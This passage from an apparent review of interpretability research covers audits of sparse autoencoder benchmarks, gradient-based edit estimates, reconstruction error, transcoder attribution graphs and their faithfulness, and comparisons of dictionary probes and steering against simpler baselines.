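The next table gives some answers to the first two questions. The noise figures come from five runs on one Gemma Scope dictionary. The smallest reliable difference is how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be, with one run each, before the gap is unlikely to be chance. The last column gives the correlation between two rankings of 35 synthetic SAEs, one by test score and the other by how closely their latents matched the true directions. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

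| Test | Noise, as a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.2% | 0.004 | – |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 1.2% | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 0.016 | – |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.2% | 0.004 | – |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 4.4% | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 6.2% | 0.086 | −0.64 |
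| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 39% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

On the one-latent probing test, a gap of 0.03, such as that between 0.72 and 0.69, is too small for two single runs to establish, and the difference was not significant even with three runs of each. The near tie with the frozen controls is therefore partly due to the coarseness of the test.

The spurious correlation removal test had a more serious problem. Chanin built a perfect dictionary for the synthetic data, whose 4,096 latents exactly matched the directions and values of the most common features. At the usual setting of ten ablated latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When researchers ablate 50 or more, better dictionaries tend to score lower. On real Gemma activations, two of four SAEs scored lower at the usual setting as training continued.

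Targeted probe perturbation failed in other ways. At its usual setting, its score was almost unrelated to true quality, and with 50 or more latents the score declined during training for all four SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests, which would remove two of the eight measures behind SAEBench's rankings. Shi and colleagues note that Matryoshka still leads on absorption, which the audit did not cover, and on a causal editing score that passed the audit.

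Chanin advises researchers to keep the reconstruction measures, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's main score. Yet most of these measures did poorly on the comparisons that SAE designers usually want to make. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the SAEs. Four of those seven describe reconstruction or the share of live latents, two come from sae-probes and one comes from RAVEL. On nine of the 34 scores, a different SAE scored best for each seed.

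A test can also be precise and still reveal little about whether a dictionary found real features. In the synthetic experiments, probes that used 16 latents were over 99% accurate for nearly every SAE, even though the average similarity between latents and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not check them against known features. They are also two of the tests on which the nearly frozen decoder came close to or equalled the trained one. A score that passes the audit is suitable for comparing dictionaries, but it does not prove that a dictionary recovered the true features.

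### From finding a latent to changing the output

Researchers often use the same kind of evidence to choose individual latents. They use correlations or probes to find latents whose activity goes along with some behaviour, then ablate or strengthen those latents to change it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that the correlation or probe result does not in general determine the effect of ablating or strengthening a latent.

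Their simplest example has an activation with two coordinates that are always equal, (x, x), and a model whose output depends only on the second. A probe that uses the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, which implies that raising that coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising it has no effect, because the model doesn't use the first coordinate, even though it contains real information about the output.

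Ordinary prompts show how a model responds only to the activations they produce. Many functions agree on all of those activations but differ elsewhere, so no statistic computed from such prompts can determine the effect of an edit that moves the activation in a new direction. Guo and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, such statistics cannot determine even the sign of the effect. In their experiments, almost all of a typical edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This was partly because they compared at most 11 similar prompts at a time, and the activations from 11 prompts can vary in at most ten dimensions.

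Anyone with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation. For an edit Δ, the first-order estimate of the effect is the average over prompts of

Δ · ∇F(h)

where F is the output, such as the log-probability of an answer, and ∇F(h) is its gradient at the activation h. It takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

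Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with a probe's prediction on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When they ablated single latents, the gradient gave the correct sign in 91–97% of the cases with any effect, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% largely because it read only the last token of the prompt, where many latents never fired. For those latents it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

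On one of Guo and colleagues' prompts, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed this, while ablating the one it had ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, with an edit only a quarter as large. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it. For every model and task they compared, sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probe coefficients.

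The gradient is accurate only for fairly small edits. When Guo and colleagues pushed activations by five times a latent's maximum, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most latents. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment on Claude used ten times the maximum. Even a correct estimate applies only to one edit, and does not establish that the latent is a feature or that the behaviour depends on it alone.

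## Whether dictionary features follow the model's own computation

According to step 5 of the argument, later layers compute with the same directions that a dictionary recovers, so an explanation in terms of latents follows the model's own steps. Researchers test this mainly by running the model with the dictionary's output in place of the real activations, or by using the latents to work out how the model reached an answer and then intervening in the model to check that account.

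### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, according to the evidence each one needs.

| Level | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some readout predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the layer | Probes can often tell whether castling is still legal even from a chess transformer with random weights, because castling rights go with the move number |
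| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of readout recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | A ReLU readout recovers two sparse features stored as +1 and −1 in one dimension, but a linear readout does not |
| 3. Identification | The method recovers the feature's direction | TopK found 99.9% of the directions in the easier synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues |
| 4. Substitution | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place | The transformer for medical records kept its top prediction at more than 98% of positions |
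| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Ablating the "short" latent impaired Gemma 2 2B's spelling, but not once Chanin and colleagues had removed the "starts with S" direction from it |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes to which nobody fitted it | In the toy network with 50 neurons, moving one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons switched the output as predicted |

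Step 4 of the argument is a claim at level 3, and step 5 is a claim at level 6. A dictionary can pass a higher level and fail a lower one. For example, the dictionary with three latents for two features satisfies level 4 because it reconstructs every activation exactly, but all its directions are wrong.

Matching a feature's direction doesn't guarantee that a latent has a causal role either. In a synthetic-data experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Bal (2026) found 22 features whose directions matched a latent's with a cosine similarity above 0.90. Two of those latents never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them could not have any effect. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, the number of such latents rose to as many as 17.

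### What reconstructions leave out

Replacing a language model's activations with their reconstructions usually makes its predictions much worse, as happened with GPT-4. Researchers call the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, e = h − ĥ, dark matter.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in a second study that Shi and colleagues review, asked whether larger dictionaries would eliminate this error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

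0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. It never falls below 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured.

They also tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear map. Such a map would predict the error perfectly if, for example, an SAE returned every activation at 90% of its true size, because the error would always be a tenth of the activation. Across published dictionaries, the map's R², averaged over the entries of the error, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the error is not just random noise.

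At a fixed L0, adding latents reduced the predictable part of the error but left the unpredictable part about the same size. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their length. Engels and colleagues suggest that the error combines features the dictionary has not learned, dense structure that doesn't fit a sparse code, and mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. To separate these, they had to assume that a linear map can't predict the SAE's own mistakes. If that assumption is right, much of the unpredictable part may come from the SAE itself, and more latents would not remove it.

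### Directions that vary widely but do little

Even the size of the reconstruction error is a poor measure of how much the error harms the model's output, because squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose the variance is 100 along a direction that later layers don't use and 1 along a direction that determines the answer. Missing the first direction adds 100 to the average squared error, while missing the second adds only 1.

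Braun and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, found a case like this. In an ordinary SAE, 593 latents clustered around the direction of highest variance. But replacing the activation's value along that direction with its value from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output.

They therefore trained end-to-end SAEs, whose loss compares the model's predictions instead of its activations. If p(t) is the model's normal probability for token t, and p̂(t) is its probability with the reconstruction in place, the main term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens of

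p(t) log(p(t)/p̂(t))

End-to-end training penalizes an SAE for changing the model's predictions. A version also trained to reproduce the activations of later layers used only two latents for one high-variance direction. At the same L0, end-to-end SAEs increased the model's loss by less than 45% of the increase caused by an ordinary SAE.

However, SAEs trained only to match the model's predictions (the KL term) learned different latents from different random seeds, and their reconstructions led later layers to compute the same output in a different way. These SAEs therefore did better on level 4 but worse on level 6. The version that also matched later activations was stable across seeds.

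A 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, also covered in Shi and colleagues' survey, gives another example of a small part of an activation having a large effect. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction based on how strongly the activation affects the model's chance of producing that token, immediately or later. They split concept vectors into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with the corresponding part of a second concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

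An SAE could thus explain over 90% of the variance in such a vector and still miss the part that most affects the answer. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether SAEs miss it. They also chose the 16 directions for their effect on output words, which favored that part in a test of output words. Shi and colleagues found no replication.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned the substitution test into a statistical guarantee. They run the SAE on calibration text and collect a pool of all the latents that rank among the K strongest on some input. On new text, they measure the model's loss when the reconstruction may use only the pool, the average gap between the model's loss with and without the ordinary reconstruction, and how often the text calls for a latent outside the pool. The certificate is

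model's loss ≤ loss using the pool + loss gap + Δ × (rate of missing latents) + margin

where Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, and the margin allows for the limited size of the sample. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the bound holds for the model's average loss on all text of the same kind. To count as informative, it has to be lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability.

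Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. In Llama, later layers were much easier to certify, because their SAEs reconstructed activations better and the errors grew less on the way to the output. This pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 Small.

But a certificate can be informative even when the reconstruction has lost much of the model's predictive ability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits per token. Suppose a model's loss is 5 bits and the reconstruction raises it to 9. The gap is 4 bits, so the bound is 13 bits plus the last two terms. If those terms total less than 2.6 bits, the bound is below the loss from uniform guessing, and the certificate is informative.

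Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that testing the original model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss than the certificate does, so the certificate is useful only as a check on the SAE. The certificate concerns level 4, and they explicitly exclude claims about what individual latents mean or cause.

### Circuits made of latents

To go beyond substitution, researchers need to explain how one latent leads to another. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a task inside a network. Marks and colleagues (2025), also reviewed by Shi and colleagues, built circuits from SAE latents. They used gradients to estimate how much each latent affects a task, much as Guo and colleagues did for single edits, and kept the latents with the largest effects. On subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys", about 100 latents accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance,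 while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

That is a large reduction, but people can read only part of these circuits. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness score of 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The researchers also kept the SAEs' errors as parts of the circuits. Removing the errors at the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the readable latents worked only together with errors that nobody had interpreted.

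SAE latents are also awkward to connect. The path from one latent to a later one often runs through an MLP, whose response depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse network that has the same job:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Suppose a transcoder latent has the value z and writes along the direction v, and a latent in a later layer has the encoder weights u. The direct contribution of the first latent to the second one's signal is

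z × (v·u)

Only z changes with the input. If v·u is 0.5, the first latent adds 2 to the later signal when z is 4, and 0.5 when z is 1. The calculation covers only the direct path through the residual stream, and it describes the original model only as well as the transcoder does.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. However, the Gemma Scope team found transcoders worse than SAEs on MLP outputs at all six layers it compared in Gemma 2 2B. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

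### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method with cross-layer transcoders. A latent in one of these reads the residual stream at a single layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the latents of every layer up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ z₁ + W₂→ℓ z₂ + ⋯ + Wℓ→ℓ zℓ

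Cross-layer transcoders shorten the circuits, because many features persist from layer to layer and a separate transcoder for each layer has to relearn them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced this path to latents in the first layer.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the small model's largest transcoder replaced all of that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of prompts. The prompts came from varied text and included only cases where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up in this test because each layer receives activations that earlier replacements have distorted.

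To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer, and keep both fixed. They then add an error term for every token and layer, equal to whatever the transcoder missed. These terms make the output match the original model's exactly, however inaccurate the transcoder is.

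When the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, every direct effect between latents is linear. The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge equals the earlier node's value multiplied by a weight, and the edges into a latent add up to its signal before the threshold. A full graph can have millions of edges, so they prune it, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

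### One acronym, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues gave the small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The name is fictional, so the model could not have memorised the acronym. Their graph gives the following account:

1. Latents respond to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". There are three for "Digital", which react to the word in different cases and contexts. All that matters here is that the word starts with D, and the three have the same connections, so the researchers treat them as one group.
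2. Attention carries this information to the end of the text. Latents there promote the first letter of each word in its proper position, such as an A in second place.
3. Other latents combine the letters. One group promotes "DA" followed by another letter, and another promotes "DAG" as a whole.
4. Separate latents register that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there. They also raise the probability of "DAG".
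5. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph takes as given.

They then tested the account in the original model by setting every latent in a group to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing a word's latents weakened the latents for its letter. The group for "DA" weakened when they suppressed the latents for either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph.

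Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 shows three main paths: one for the last digit of the sum and two for its approximate size, at moderate and low precision. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but was less reliable for predicting the new value.

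### How much the graphs explain

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that attribution graphs directly explain only the replacement model. A graph might show a latent for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin", but this explains the original model only if the two models work the same way. Matching outputs can't establish that, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Interventions like those on the acronym partly answer the objection, because researchers measure their effects in the original model.

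But these interventions are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents, kept the attention patterns fixed, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They therefore ran broader checks on the small model. When they ablated single latents, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. They also compared the effects of the same change in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared difference between them was about 40% of the effect's squared size. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. This is decent evidence that short stretches of a graph follow the model's computation, but much weaker evidence that long ones do.

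Even an accurate graph may leave out the interesting part of a computation. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion study. According to Shi and colleagues, Lindsey's team felt they had gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even these successes covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In graphs for the small model, 61% of the influence that reached the output came along paths with no error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the figure was 37%. Error nodes can dominate on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace how the model came to refuse.

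Fixing the attention patterns leaves other explanations out of the graph. In one example, Haiku was asked which of three years World War II ended in, and correctly answered B. The graph traces this answer to a latent that fires on tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because the model did that while computing its attention patterns.

The graphs also show only active latents, although inactive ones can matter just as much. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes something up, the researchers had to find out why those latents were inactive. They did this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

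The fixed weights v·u between latents could in principle show how the latents connect across all prompts at once. But millions of latents share the residual stream, and pairs that never fire together can have large weights between them because their directions happen to overlap. For a latent that promotes names of games, many of the largest weights connected it to unrelated latents. Favoring pairs that fire together removed many of these connections, but this approach misses cases where one latent consistently prevents another from firing.

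### The right output by the wrong mechanism

Olah (2025) showed in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs using a different method from the layer's own, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Olah asks readers to treat the informal note like preliminary results from a colleague.

The original layer computes the absolute value of each input entry with two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs, most with only a few nonzero entries, learns the same two functions for each entry. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that fired on p and output the absolute values of all its entries at once. The transcoder had memorised p, although the original layer processes it like any other input.

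A simplified version with three entries shows how this works. If no entry is negative, the correct output is the same as the input. A faithful transcoder has one latent for each entry. An unfaithful one can use

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) and ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

for the three entries, and a fourth latent, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which contributes to all three outputs.

| Input | Original layer | Unfaithful transcoder | Active latents: faithful, unfaithful |
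|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1, 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3, 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2, 0 |

If the training data contain only inputs like the first two, the unfaithful transcoder makes no errors and uses fewer latents, so training favours it. It then fails on the third input. Memorising requires both repetition in the data and pressure for sparsity, because it gains little when data points don't repeat, and using fewer latents has no benefit without that pressure. In Olah's experiments, the product of the two determined whether a memorising latent appeared.

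Real transcoders have to match the model after every layer, so they have less freedom to diverge from it than a program judged only by its final answer. But real training text contains many repeated passages, and a language model may itself have memorised some of them. A latent for a famous quotation could therefore be faithful or unfaithful, and the inputs that activate it would look the same either way.

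The remedy that Olah proposes uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the original layer's output to (1.1, 1, 1) but the unfaithful transcoder's to (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The outputs at p are identical, but the Jacobians are not. Olah therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

|J_MLP − J_transcoder|²

The full tables would take a great deal of computation, so training instead compares how the two outputs change after a small step in a random direction. In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three entries were still slightly wrong.

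Olah also explains why the penalty might not work as well on a language model. A transcoder could imitate the right Jacobian with latents that have large weights but are barely active. And in a layer with superposition, matching the Jacobian exactly may not be desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features, the Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which are irrelevant to the computation being studied.

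### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping a step of the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small, hand-built network that checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The network's first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly with no active latents at the second layer. Its first-layer latents responded to combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two steps.

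The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of everything a latent writes, taken as a single vector. A latent that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a total length of √4 = 2, while four latents that each write with length 1 to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. The penalty is therefore smaller for an early latent that writes to many layers than for a series of latents that each take one step.

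A similar problem may exist in language models. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had about the same number throughout. On the text of a software licence, separate transcoders for Gemma 2 2B had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents also fired on other texts and could change the verb form the model predicted. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent latents and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit in these cases, so the cross-layer version could still be correct.

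Ameisen and colleagues had themselves noticed a possible case in the Copenhagen example. Separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph could not show this, so making the graph easier to read may have removed a real step.

Other researchers have proposed dividing the model into different kinds of parts. In the graph for addition, each sum had its own latent, like an entry in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues have suggested replacing such latents with a smaller set of linear maps, each active on few inputs, but Shi and colleagues report that this work is at an early stage. Another approach is to decompose the model's weights directly.

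### Tests in 2026

Replacement models have since improved at matching outputs, at least on some tasks. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replaced all 32 targeted MLPs in FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator, with no error terms to correct them. On 512 prompts, the images were similar to the originals but not identical. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier worked almost normally when transcoders replaced only its later layers, but its accuracy fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. Cross-layer and separate transcoders did about equally well.

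*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports the highest match, with a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of one task, so matching was easier than on the varied text where Ameisen and colleagues got 50%. The paper found no circuits of the kind it calls extractive in this model, and concludes that a poor replacement can't be the reason. That conclusion is too strong, because a transcoder that matches nearly every output can still use the wrong mechanism, as in the example with p.

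A stronger test uses the replacement to predict how the original will behave. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained sparse adapters to capture what changes when developers fine-tune a language model to reason at length. Some of the adapters' latents were associated with hesitation. Removing them shortened the answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same latents in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers and reduced accuracy only slightly. This result is at level 5 because it confirms the effect of one group of latents but not a whole chain of steps.

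Anthropic's circuits update of May 2026, which Shi and colleagues review, comes closer to level 6. It tested whether the connections in a replacement model help predict the effects of interventions. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five latents that fired on similar text but had different effects when strengthened. A language model then ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to change the output in a given way. A score of 0 means the language model always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

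| Information given | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates the latent most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it most, plus the later latents it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions of latents were barely better than chance at separating these candidates. Adding connections to later latents helped, which is some evidence that the replacement model's connections are related to the original's. But the sample was only ten groups, chosen to be difficult, and the predictions were often wrong even with all the information. Shi and colleagues found no independent audit of attribution graphs comparable to Chanin's audit of SAEBench.

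## How dictionaries perform on practical tasks

A dictionary can be useful without following every step of a model's computation. If its latents come close to the model's concepts, they should make it easier to detect a concept in a text or to change what the model writes. Researchers can test this by comparing dictionaries with simpler methods on the same task. Several teams did so in early 2025, and most of the results were unfavorable to dictionaries.

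### Detecting a named concept

The obvious alternative to a probe on a dictionary's latents is a linear probe trained on the layer's activations with labelled examples. The linear probe can use any direction in the layer, while the probe on latents is limited to the dictionary's directions, so the linear probe should do better when data are plentiful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage from latents where data are poor, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). A linear probe trained on few examples can fit chance patterns in the training set, and a probe limited to a handful of meaningful latents might avoid them.

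The study collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and classified each text using Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. Its SAE probes used sparse probing, as in SAEBench, with 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and four other standard classifiers, all applied to the activation itself. The score, AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

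When so many classifiers are compared on test data, some SAE probes will win by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. With SAE probes among the options and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without SAE probes.

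They then made the data worse. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made positive examples as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. In some settings the practitioner picked SAE probes on as many as 40 tasks, but average performance never improved meaningfully. (Flipped labels also spoil the validation data, so there they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which still did at least as well.)

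Logistic regression also tended to do better on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did fire across languages. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" could describe a latent that fires only in English or one that fires across languages, so distinguishing them requires a test in another language.

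An earlier Anthropic note had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that read only the last token. But the baselines were still reading one token. The researchers gave them the whole text too, with a probe that computes

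score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + a₃(v·x₃) + ⋯

Here xₜ is the activation at token t and v is the direction the probe detects. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose activations lie along a second learned direction. Against this baseline, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. A post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that throughout the work, SAEs showed promising results but lost their advantage when compared with stronger baselines.

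### Harmful intent and DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task closer to safety work. They wanted to detect harmful requests, even those containing a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around the model's refusals. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They also included requests that only look harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

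A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected sparse probes to do best. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

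The SAE's output was missing some of the information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary test, which uses familiar prompts, would therefore have mostly missed the loss.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and similar differences before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

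Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and gave fundamental research on them a lower priority. They said this result alone would not have been enough, but other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget a subject), and there were few positive results with a fair baseline. They did not call SAEs useless, and the company still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

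### Steering

To steer a model is to change its activations so that it writes about a chosen concept, usually by adding a multiple of some direction v to each activation:

h → h + αv

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent was an early example of steering a model with an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other methods on 500 concepts, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that include it, and the unsteered Gemma model supplied 72 that do not. Methods that need training used these responses as their data.

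One such method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on the second group from the average on the first and uses the result as v. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

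A language model graded each steered response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any grade is zero, so a response that mentions nothing but bridges gets no credit for its bridges. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

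| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Bad labels account for most of the SAEs' poor detection score. Wu and colleagues note that automatically written labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss abstract concepts. When they chose the latent using the training examples instead of the labels, the score rose to 0.917, but a classifier that only counts words did about as well. Choosing the latent this way did not improve steering, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, was among the worst at steering. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily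 produce it, which agrees with what Guo and colleagues proved about correlations and edits.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, built a remedy on that difference. They start from the tokens that a latent's direction promotes most when it passes straight to the model's output. If the latent also fires on those tokens, it has a high input score. For the output score, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, find the best-placed of its tokens, and calculate

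(1 − r/V)p

where r is that token's rank among the model's predictions, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores occurred mainly in early layers, and high output scores mainly in late layers.

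Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as scored by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
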